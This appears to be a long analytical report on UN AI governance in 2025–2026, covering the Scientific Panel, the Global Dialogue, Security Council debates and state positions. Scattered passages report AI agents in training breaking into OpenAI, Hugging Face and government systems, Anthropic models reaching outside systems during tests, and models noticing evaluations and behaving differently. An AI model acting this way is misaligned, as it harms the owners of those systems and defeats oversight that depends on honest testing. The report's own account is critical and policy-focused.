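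The Dialogue is "a platform to discuss international cooperation" for governments, companies, civil society and others. Its seven topics include safe AI systems, human oversight, human rights, open-source models and the needs of developing countries. It meets once a year for up to two days, alongside an existing UN conference. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary that governments don't negotiate. Governments will first try to reach agreement with the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs must hold consultations on "common understandings" about priorities, as input to a review of the Compact.

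The resolution provides hardly any money. It asks the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates" and encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) noted that the UN had allocated no new regular funds to the Dialogue.

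The resolution doesn't give the Panel access to models, data centres or company staff, and it doesn't ask states to make their companies cooperate. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has the power to demand data from developers or governments, or to recommend rules. A Panel member who wants to see a laboratory's internal test results has to ask, and the laboratory can refuse. The Panel also couldn't claim access as an implied power under the International Court of Justice's 1949 reasoning, because it can summarise existing research without entering a laboratory.

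### How the drafts changed

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, which lasted about six months. The draft's exclusion of military AI changed repeatedly, as did its wording on the AI governance agreement that the process was supposed to produce.

| Version | Military AI | Planned agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Second revision, 4 June 2025 | Describes the Global Digital Compact as covering the non-military domain | A chapter on AI in the review of the Compact |
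| Third revision, 24 June | The resolution itself focuses on non-military AI | A General Assembly resolution |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The resolution and the activities of both bodies exclude military AI | A negotiated declaration |
| Adopted text, 26 August | As in July | "Common understandings" reached through consultations |

In the second revision of the United Nations' draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, the words "non-military domain" appeared only in a description of the Compact. They did not directly limit the Panel, so its members could have argued that they were free to study an army's use of a commercial model. The next draft applied the limit to the resolution, which "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. The Panel could still have examined military uses, since a limit on a resolution's subject does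 not necessarily limit the work of the body it creates. The July draft extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly adopted that wording almost unchanged.

The planned agreement became more ambitious in June and then much less so. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), the idea of a General Assembly resolution on AI governance was contentious. A declaration in its place would still have required negotiating a text. The final wording requires only consultations and does not specify what form a common understanding would take.

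Some changes made the Panel stronger. The early June draft only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but later versions required it. Governments also argued about their own influence over the Panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that the bloc of developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and play a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any such influence. The July draft dropped an instruction to give due consideration to governments' nominations, but the final text restored it.

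### The separate track for military AI

The General Assembly deals with military AI through its First Committee, which handles disarmament. On 24 December 2024, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, from pre-design to decommissioning. It encourages governments to discuss the subject and asks the Secretary-General to report on their views, focusing on matters other than autonomous weapons, which the Geneva talks already cover. It does not set up an expert panel, and any UN work to share knowledge on the subject depends on voluntary contributions.

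Resolution 79/239 excludes civilian AI, and resolution 79/325 excludes military AI. This division works well enough for a missile guidance system or a maths tutor, but a frontier model is harder to place. The same model can write software for a bank and summarise intelligence for an army, and during training nobody may have decided which customers will get it. The Panel can study the model as a civilian product. If an army buys it, resolution 79/239 applies to that use, but the UN's military AI process has no scientific body to assess the evidence.

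The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has already had to apply the exclusion in its preliminary report, which leaves out military AI and autonomous weapons. The Panel also treated the malicious use of chemical and biological technology as outside its mandate to the extent that it concerns the military domain, but listed such use by non-state actors as a risk that researchers still understand poorly. The Panel can therefore examine whether a model that is good at virology would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether it would help a government's weapons programme, even though the model might give both the same answers.

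### The vote of February 2026

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the Panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The 40 on the Secretary-General's list came from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. Most are academics, but some have worked in industry, including Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Silvio Savarese, who has been chief scientist at Salesforce. The members later elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for warning about the risks of advanced AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

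The United States asked for a recorded vote on the list, which was approved by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not take part. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside Russia and China. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian member, citing that member's close links with Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

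The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

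The objection misdescribes resolution 79/325. The Charter allows the Assembly to start studies and discuss any matter within its scope, and neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can regulate anything. The UN describes the Panel as "not a regulatory body" in UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*. The objection makes more sense as a warning about what might follow, since other governments had wanted a negotiated text on AI governance and could try again. The United States has no veto in the Assembly, so it could not stop the appointments. But it hosts most of the frontier developers, and it had announced that it did not accept the Panel's authority to study them.

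Supporters had different expectations of the Panel. China's representative wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" in the Panel's work. Britain's representative asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

### What the first report found

The Panel held its first meeting in March 2026 and had about three months to prepare a report for the Dialogue. Its members met in person for three days and online more than 60 times. The comparable climate panel, the IPCC, takes six to seven years to produce an assessment, which allows extensive review of drafts. The AI panel called its report preliminary and said it would consult outside experts more widely afterwards.

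The Scientific Panel had to work within existing resources, so it relied on borrowed staff and voluntary contributions. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, part of the Secretariat, coordinated the work. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing, and the ITU, UNESCO and other UN bodies lent rapporteurs. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor created by the founder of eBay, contributed money or help in kind.

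The report covers far more than frontier models. In health, for example, the Panel described how machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "smallpox" into "syphilis". But the Panel treated the concentration of frontier AI as a problem for everyone. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese ones 35, and the rest of the world 13. Companies made 91 per cent of all these models. About 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

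The Panel found that developers largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Assurance of safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill". No outsider verifies the risk thresholds developers set for themselves. Testing is also getting harder, because models can sometimes detect a test and behave differently during it. The Panel concluded that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

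The Panel found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company policies, but little evidence of how well they work. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to act, but it may arrive too late to be useful. Evidence about AI dates quickly. For example, the Panel reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months.

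The Panel came closest to a proposal when it discussed regular meetings between developers, governments and scientists. It thought existing venues were too partial and irregular, and called a UN platform "one promising option", leaving the choice to governments.

### The dispute over independence

Days after the report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the Panel had not shown that it was independent. They did not accuse anyone of improper influence, but said readers could not check for it because the Panel had named its donors without giving the amounts or conditions, and had published no declarations of its members' interests. Virginia Dignum had herself served on the High-level Advisory Body that proposed the Panel.

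The researchers compared how other bodies handle conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the WHO discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Resolution 79/325 requires the AI panel's members to disclose conflicts, so the information should already exist. Publishing it would be a simple remedy, and it matters more for this panel than for many others because the companies it studies also employ many of the leading experts.

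The researchers also objected to how the Panel handled disagreement. Its task includes documenting where scientists disagree, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and adds only that no member has to endorse every point. A reader can't tell whether two members or fifteen had doubts about a finding. They asked the Panel to publish its method, its records of deliberation and the minority views.

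Critics also pointed out that the Panel warned against relying on developers' own assessments, yet based many of its claims about AI's abilities on benchmark scores and other data from developers or people close to them. This is a fair point, although the Panel had little choice. It cannot test models or demand data, so for unreleased models it has to use what companies and their chosen evaluators publish. It could still state which findings depend on a company's own account and how far anyone else has confirmed them.

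Of the report's eight main findings, one is about inequality between languages and regions, another about poor countries' lack of influence over AI, and others about human rights and the spread of false information. The claim that the report neglects the harms of existing AI in favour of catastrophic risk is therefore less convincing. But the researchers are right that the Panel didn't explain how it chose or ranked its topics.

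The Panel does not appear to have replied publicly to the article, but its report answers part of the criticism. Members have promised, as UN experts on mission, not to take instructions from any government or other source. The drafting staff answer to the Panel on substance and to their university only on administrative matters. The Panel also had full discretion over the content, whereas governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line. The report does not answer the criticisms about donors' conditions and members' interests. Tucker and colleagues proposed pooled funding and a clear separation from the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims. Those changes would need action by the UN and its member states.

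### The September brief on AI agents

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York, the Panel released its first thematic brief. It covered misalignment, when an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. Its main case was an incident between May and July 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

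The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel's press release for the brief, Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together outside a laboratory experiment. The Panel found that stopping the agents this time did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

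*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, relies on second-hand evidence: disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, and wider research. METR's work makes the account more reliable than a company statement alone would be. But the Panel had no right to examine OpenAI's records or question its engineers, and if the two companies had kept quiet, it would have had no incident to analyse. The Panel also acknowledged that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

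In keeping with the resolution, the brief contains no recommendations. Instead, the Panel reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger and presented their methods as options, including incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. It also suggested that keeping AI safe may no longer be only a question of how companies govern themselves, and may now bear on states' collective security. That is about as close as a non-prescriptive body can come to asking governments to act.

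Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), three of the Umeå group, objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief attributed OpenAI's failings to its AI agents. They argued that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because the company had given them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route. They thought legal liability was already a sufficient basis for action and did not depend on contested predictions of catastrophe.

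Their criticism of the language is partly justified. The Panel explained that it used words such as "goal" and "cheat" only as shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour follows from companies' choices. Yet it also described agents as willingly accepting a "sacrifice" for the benefit of the group, which suggests a motive. The two sides are closer on responsibility than the article implies. The Panel's press release describes the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson of the incident, and the brief discusses civil liability, including the difficulty of proving causation and covering losses too large for one firm. A company can be negligent and also use training methods that produce agents that are hard to control.

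The critics also wanted more emphasis on liability as a solution. The Panel could have given liability more space, but recommending a liability law would have exceeded its mandate.

### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, it drew 163 national delegations, more than 60 ministers, over 1,000 organisations and more than 3,000 participants in all. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 170 countries and 4,200 participants. On either count, far more governments took part than in any of the AI summits since Bletchley.

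Camelli and de Mooij had warned in January that the meeting should not become two days of scripted national statements. They wanted the first two Dialogues to produce a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a framework with six annexes for governments to negotiate. One annex would have set common methods for evaluating frontier models and thresholds for what developers must disclose. But, as they acknowledged, resolution 79/325 gave the Dialogue no power to negotiate, so governments would have had to negotiate the framework elsewhere or change the Dialogue's format.

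The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote the summary. Its recurring themes were unequal access to AI among countries, the need for skills and infrastructure, the protection of human rights and children, and wider cooperation that includes companies and civil society. These are mostly the concerns of countries that use AI without building it, understandably, since such countries were the great majority at the meeting. The summary records areas of convergence but commits nobody to anything. If a government called in Geneva for developers to report large training runs, the co-chairs could record the proposal, but developers would not have to comply.

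Smaller meetings could focus on narrower subjects. The AI talks at the G7 summit in France that summer covered child safety, supply chains and the sharing of incident reports, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

It is hard to establish which frontier developers took part in the Dialogue because the attendance figures combine companies with universities, charities and other organisations. Executives from several leading AI companies joined the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission, but that is a separate body, and membership is not evidence of attendance at the Dialogue. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of both the Panel and the Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that the companies had called on governments to unite on AI safety but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed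 it.

The Dialogue could do little about that, since it can only invite companies to attend. Oweke thought smaller coalitions could form around urgent problems, citing one on child safety started by France, Spain and UNICEF, the UN children's agency. A similar group on frontier models could include the states that host data centres or make chips. It would not need the approval of all 193 UN members, but it would have only the powers its own governments brought to it.

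### Whether this is an AI mandate

The Panel has a full mandate, meaning both a task and the powers to carry it out. It assesses published evidence on civilian AI, which requires little more than experts, a secretariat and the freedom to publish. It published its brief on AI agents about two months after the incident, whereas a body with a long assessment cycle might have taken years. An account that no company or rival state controls is useful to a government with no AI specialists.

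The Dialogue's mandate is more limited. Governments gave it the task of discussing AI and the power to hold a meeting. Camelli and de Mooij described its mandate as turning scattered AI initiatives into "a coherent governance architecture", but that is their ambition for the meeting, which the resolution does not provide for. The Dialogue may help governments find common ground, especially if the consultations in 2027 succeed.

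Neither body has a mandate to oversee developers, so OpenAI or DeepSeek can ignore everything the Panel publishes without breaking any rule. The American objection and the hopes of some supporters both rest on mistaking assessment and discussion for an early form of regulation. Assessment and discussion could lead to regulation, as the IPCC's reports informed the climate treaties, but governments would have to take that step separately.

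The Panel could still do more with its existing powers. Nothing in resolution 79/325 prevents it from sending every frontier developer the same questions, for example about how they test models that they use only internally, and publishing a list of which companies answered. The list would fit the Panel's mandate because it would record the available evidence, not recommend policy. Companies could refuse to reply, but governments would then know which ones had refused.

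## The dispute over a wider UN role, September to December 2026

The Scientific Panel published its brief on AI agents on 21 September 2026, and two days later the Security Council took up the same subject. World leaders were in New York for the General Assembly's annual debate. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 speeches in the debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. By the end of November, governments had argued about the UN's role in the Council, in a committee of the Assembly and at a summit in Barbados.

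### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

The Council had already discussed AI at formal meetings that Britain convened in July 2023 and the United States convened in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired another in September 2025. France, which held the Council's rotating presidency in September 2026, called the first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the risk that people lose control of them.

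France argued that frontier AI falls within the Council's remit because it gives people easier access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is a good precedent for this view. In it, the Council declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to peace and ordered every state to pass laws keeping them from terrorists and other non-state groups. If a model could give such a group the skills of a trained virologist, the Council could treat the model as part of the same threat.

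The argument fits loss of control less well, because nobody intends the attack and there may be no hostile state or armed group behind it. But such an accident can still cause a dispute between governments. As the Center on International Cooperation noted, the Australian prime minister revealed that same day that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a state database of health statistics. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory had entered an American military network instead, the US government would have had to decide quickly whether it was under attack.

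Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, reported that French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot wanted AI to advance no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks. Barrot urged governments to write common rules within the UN, strengthen safeguards and create a global mechanism to govern AI. Britain's foreign secretary also wanted safe AI, openness from AI companies and better protection against accidents, but described these as governments' duties.

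The meeting was a briefing, at which invited experts speak and Council members respond. Xinhua's report, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), mentions no resolution or other agreed text. Holding the meeting was much easier than adopting a resolution would have been, because permanent members cannot veto the Council's agenda.

### What Bengio and the companies asked for

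Bengio told the Council about the AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI's tests that summer and broken into Hugging Face. "They took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human," he said (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Hugging Face's investigators had counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

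Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, and licensing of frontier AI. The Panel he co-chairs could not call for licensing in its reports, which have to be non-prescriptive. He was entitled to give his opinion, but it would hardly have reassured a government that already suspected the Panel of leading to regulation.

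Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models. He also wanted rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other of new weaknesses. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (Reuters, 2026) quotes him as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

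Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three kinds of agreement. The first would be narrow bans that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second would let states assess what frontier models can do and verify that others keep their commitments. The third would set common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and create a system for notifying governments of incidents that matter to global security.

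Clément Delangue heads Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. He suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Outside experts could use these to check a developer's account of an incident, although the traces could also contain passwords or details useful to attackers. Delangue warned against frightening, science-fiction language about AI. He considered unequal access to powerful AI the greater danger, so he wanted wider use of open-source tools.

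The speakers largely agreed about incident reporting, and Altman and Amodei both wanted common testing standards. Amodei went furthest towards oversight by asking for verification between states, but Xinhua did not report that he or Altman asked for a UN inspectorate. Altman asked for much less than he and his co-founders had in 2023, when they proposed an agency to inspect systems and restrict their deployment.

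Some of these requests don't depend on governments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face could agree on a definition of an incident and start a common register immediately. They would need governments to bring in companies that refused to join, and to give other states a right to the information. It is also unclear what Chinese developers would accept. Zhang (2026) wrote in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that the two companies were expected to brief the Council, but Xinhua named neither among the speakers.

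### Why the United States objected

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI, whether in the Council or in other forums, "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also told the Council that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to Shang and Tan.

Kratsios had taken a similar position at the Council's debate a year earlier. In September 2025 he rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" over AI, and said that a prosperous future depended on the independence and sovereignty of nations rather than bureaucratic management. The 2026 wording is slightly more accommodating, since the objection is to where governments' talks about AI might lead, not to the talks themselves. Trump was blunter the day before the Council met, telling the General Assembly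 that "There is no global government" in a wider attack on multilateralism (IANS, *Trump criticises UN, multilateralism, declares 'there's no global govt'*, 2026).

This position is hard to reconcile with the US representative's argument in February, when she opposed the Scientific Panel partly on the grounds that the UN should concentrate on peace and security. In September the Security Council, which is responsible for peace and security, considered AI as a security risk, and the American government still warned against going further. The US therefore objects less to which part of the UN deals with AI than to any international body acquiring authority over American developers.

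The Trump administration does not reject every international check involving AI. In his 2025 speech to the Assembly, Trump announced an American-led effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. Inspectors would use AI under that plan, but no one would inspect the AI companies. The plan was still based on the idea that states may need to check each other's promises about biological weapons, which is close to the first item on Amodei's list.

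### What China means by the "main channel"

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the September meeting that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that developing countries should have more say. He wanted governments to align their rules and technical standards and soon reach a widely agreed global framework. He also called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026).

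Much of the speech was about access. Fu defended each country's right to choose its own AI products and criticised exclusive groups that force others to take sides. He returned to the subject in a Council debate on 24 November, objecting to "erecting technological barriers" and to stretching the idea of national security too far (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)). His objections could apply to American controls on chip exports, although he did not name the United States in the remarks Xinhua quoted.

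The Chinese government has welcomed the UN's existing bodies. In September 2025 its deputy foreign minister called the Panel and the Dialogue important platforms for communication, building consensus and cooperation (Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). In the reported parts of these statements, China does not offer foreign inspectors access to any Chinese laboratory. A framework based on wide agreement would also give China considerable influence over its contents.

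Fu used the same September speech to invite more countries to join WAICO, the organisation that China founded in Shanghai outside the UN. This can be compatible with seeking a wider UN role, since a state may want the UN to set general principles and a smaller organisation to provide training and technology. But if WAICO began to write its own technical standards, China would have to decide whether to work mainly through the UN or through WAICO.

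Russia also wants governments to keep control. Its deputy representative told the September meeting that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that international talks should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. An intergovernmental process would leave less room for companies and civil society, which take part in the Global Dialogue.

### The Bridgetown summit

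Barbados and the UN co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Tan (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, reported more than 250 participants from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. The organisers wanted to narrow the gap between the growing risks of AI and many countries' ability to deal with them, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

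The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it mainly asks governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models, to give every country access to a basic level of computing power.

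Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said the safety summit had spent so much time on capacity because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people from them. She said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", and the Finnish minister at the summit thought it had been heeded there (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*).

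Guterres asked for investment and also urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He told reporters that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", and that governments were too often "playing catch-up" (allAfrica (2026)). The framework would include comparable evaluations of powerful systems, shared terms, and openness about serious incidents and near misses. He did not think one model of regulation would suit every country.

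The next day Guterres told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He said companies must also be accountable, because people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy only where somebody holds the makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). In those fields, however, national regulators do most of the licensing and punishing. The comparison therefore supports international baselines that governments enforce at home more than a UN body that disciplines companies directly.

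A year is very little time to agree on independent oversight. Governments took eleven months to turn the promises in the Global Digital Compact into a panel and a dialogue, and agreeing on oversight would be harder. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how much effort to put into a deadline that no state has formally accepted.

### The vote in the Second Committee

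The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic development, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance late on 24 November, New York time. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported a vote of 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, and dated it 25 November, the date of the UN's press release. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reported 42 abstentions.

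Under the draft, the Assembly would confirm the UN's role in convening talks on how civilian AI can serve development, and would support the work of the Panel and the Dialogue. One of its thirteen paragraphs provides that states should respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. Russia's deputy representative, Dmitry Chumakov, presented it as a text for countries that want to build their digital future without a few states and corporations dictating to them.

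The draft's reported contents would not let anyone inspect, license or stop a developer. The draft would leave the Panel and the Dialogue with the same basic functions, so the dispute was mostly about who gets to shape the UN's discussion of AI and when.

| Who | What they objected to | Type of objection |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The draft favours particular technologies and approaches | Substance |
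| Zambia, which abstained | Poorer countries have no secured funds to take part properly in the second Dialogue | Substance |
| EU, through Ireland | The draft departs from an earlier commitment and tries to influence a separate UN digital policy process too soon | Mostly procedure |
| Britain | The draft lacks consensus | Procedure |
| Canada, with Australia and New Zealand | Mainly procedural concerns | Procedure |
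| Mexico, which voted in favour | States should respect the mandates already given to the Panel and the Dialogue | Procedure |

The procedural objections deserve some weight. Under Resolution 79/325, governments are to reach common understandings on AI through consultations that end in 2027. If any group of states can put a competing text to a vote before then, governments may spend their time on rival resolutions instead of the consultations. Russia answered that its draft did not duplicate existing processes. But two months earlier it had told the Security Council that talks on AI must rest on consensus, and 57 states opposed the draft.

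Governments can also cite procedure to avoid openly rejecting a sponsor. Many Western governments have been reluctant to support Russian initiatives since the invasion of Ukraine, and this one's co-sponsors would not have made it more attractive to them. The public explanations don't establish how much that mattered. The need for a vote was not unusual, since the committee settled twelve of its thirteen texts that day by recorded vote. The size of the opposition was more unusual. The committee approved a text on trade by 134 votes to three, and one on sand and dust storms by 179 to three.

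The result does not show how many states favour a wider UN role. European governments voted in February to appoint the Panel, and France asked the Security Council in September for common rules and a global mechanism. But in November the EU opposed a text that would have supported the Panel. The United States opposed both the Panel's appointment and the November text, for its own reasons. Developing countries didn't vote as a bloc. Mexico supported the draft, Zambia abstained and Paraguay voted against it.

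The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. Every UN member has a seat on the Second Committee, so the final vote is usually similar to the committee's. If the Assembly adopts the resolution, it will be a recommendation supported by well under half of the UN's 193 members.

### How much each side wants the UN to do

Most of these governments would accept some UN role in AI. They differ over how far it should extend beyond meetings and scientific reports.

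| Who | What they want from the UN | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Dialogue that does not turn into governance | Convening |
| Russia | Intergovernmental talks and support for the existing bodies, with controls decided nationally | Convening and assessing |
| China | A main channel for reaching a widely agreed framework and aligning standards | Convening, assessing and some common baselines |
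| France | Common rules, stronger safeguards and a global mechanism | Setting baselines and perhaps verifying |
| Guterres | Common baselines, shared methods of evaluation and independent oversight | Setting baselines and verifying |

Bengio's licensing proposal comes closest to enforcement, because a licensing body has to be able to refuse a licence. Amodei wanted verification, but his proposals would also work through a treaty outside the UN. Participants at Bridgetown asked mainly for capacity, which is not on this scale. No government in the table publicly asked for a UN body that could punish a company.

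The largest practical disagreement is over common minimum standards, such as a shared definition of a serious incident or a minimum set of tests before release. France, China and Guterres have all called for common rules or standards of some kind, although they may want very different ones. The American government objects to such standards even though they would not require inspectors.

### Sovereignty

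The American and Chinese governments both appeal to sovereignty. Kratsios used it to argue that international bodies should not control AI, while Fu used it to criticize states that exploit a technological lead to interfere in other countries' affairs. A majority of states cannot impose binding rules on either country, because the General Assembly can only make recommendations and both countries have a veto in the Security Council.

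A more serious worry for the United States is the UN's indirect influence. Diplomats often copy agreed wording from one UN resolution to the next, and national regulators can adopt it as a ready-made standard. A baseline that the UN had only recommended could appear a few years later in the purchasing rules of fifty governments. An American developer selling to them would then have to meet a standard that its own government had rejected.

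That is a fair reason to care about the wording of a nonbinding text, but it is also a reason to take part in the drafting, because other governments can write baselines without the United States, including outside the UN, as the EU has done. A state that accepts inspections by treaty is exercising its sovereignty. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held in the *Wimbledon* case of 1923 that the right to enter into international commitments is an attribute of sovereignty.

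Other countries have sovereign interests too. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice found that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. A government could try to invoke that rule if an American company's AI agent had entered its database. It would have to show that the American authorities knew about the intrusion, which would be difficult if the company itself noticed late.

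### Competition

The competitive argument against a UN role is that only careful countries would observe its restraints. If the United States waited six months for an international body to approve a model while a Chinese company kept training, American developers would lose part of their lead. The first very dangerous model might then come from the developer that had taken fewer precautions.

"The race is not a law of nature," Bengio told the Council, and he said the companies could slow down if they chose. He is right that each company sets its own pace, but that doesn't settle what a cautious company should do when its rivals carry on. The companies can reasonably answer that one of them stopping would change little.

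Competition is a good reason not to slow down unilaterally, but a much weaker reason to reject an agreement that both sides can check. It also has little to do with most of what Altman and Amodei requested. A government can agree on what counts as an incident without losing a technological lead, although having to report too much detail may give away useful information.

### Equity

Cuba told the Second Committee that developing countries need a meaningful role in creating, using and governing AI. The case for this is that people everywhere will live with the consequences of frontier models, while a few companies and governments make the decisions. The UN is the obvious place to correct that because nearly every state is a member with one vote in the General Assembly.

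A vote is of limited use to a government that cannot afford to prepare for the meeting. Zambia abstained over this problem, and a modest travel and training fund would do more to solve it than another resolution affirming everyone's right to participate. Governments with their own testers could also use AI more safely, for example by checking how a model performs in local languages before putting it in a clinic.

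The computing pools proposed at Bridgetown would help with that sort of work but would not give small countries much influence over frontier development. By the earlier estimate for 2023 chips, a pool of 1,000 such chips would need almost ten months to perform the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A pool of that size would be plenty for adapting and testing models whose weights are public.

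The Bridgetown proposals also leave a tension between equity and safety unresolved. Open models and wider access to chips give poorer countries more independence, and Delangue argued for spreading both capabilities and control. But each additional developer or copy of a dangerous model makes supervision harder. Governments could share computing power and tested models freely while restricting the weights of the most dangerous models, but they would have to agree on which models to restrict.

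### Safety

The safety case for a UN role begins with the argument that harm from AI can cross borders. Bengio told the Council that none of its members could contain the threat alone. The incidents of 2026 support the narrower point that an accident in one country can spread to systems in another. They don't establish that a catastrophic loss of control is likely, and the Panel had declined to estimate the probability of one.

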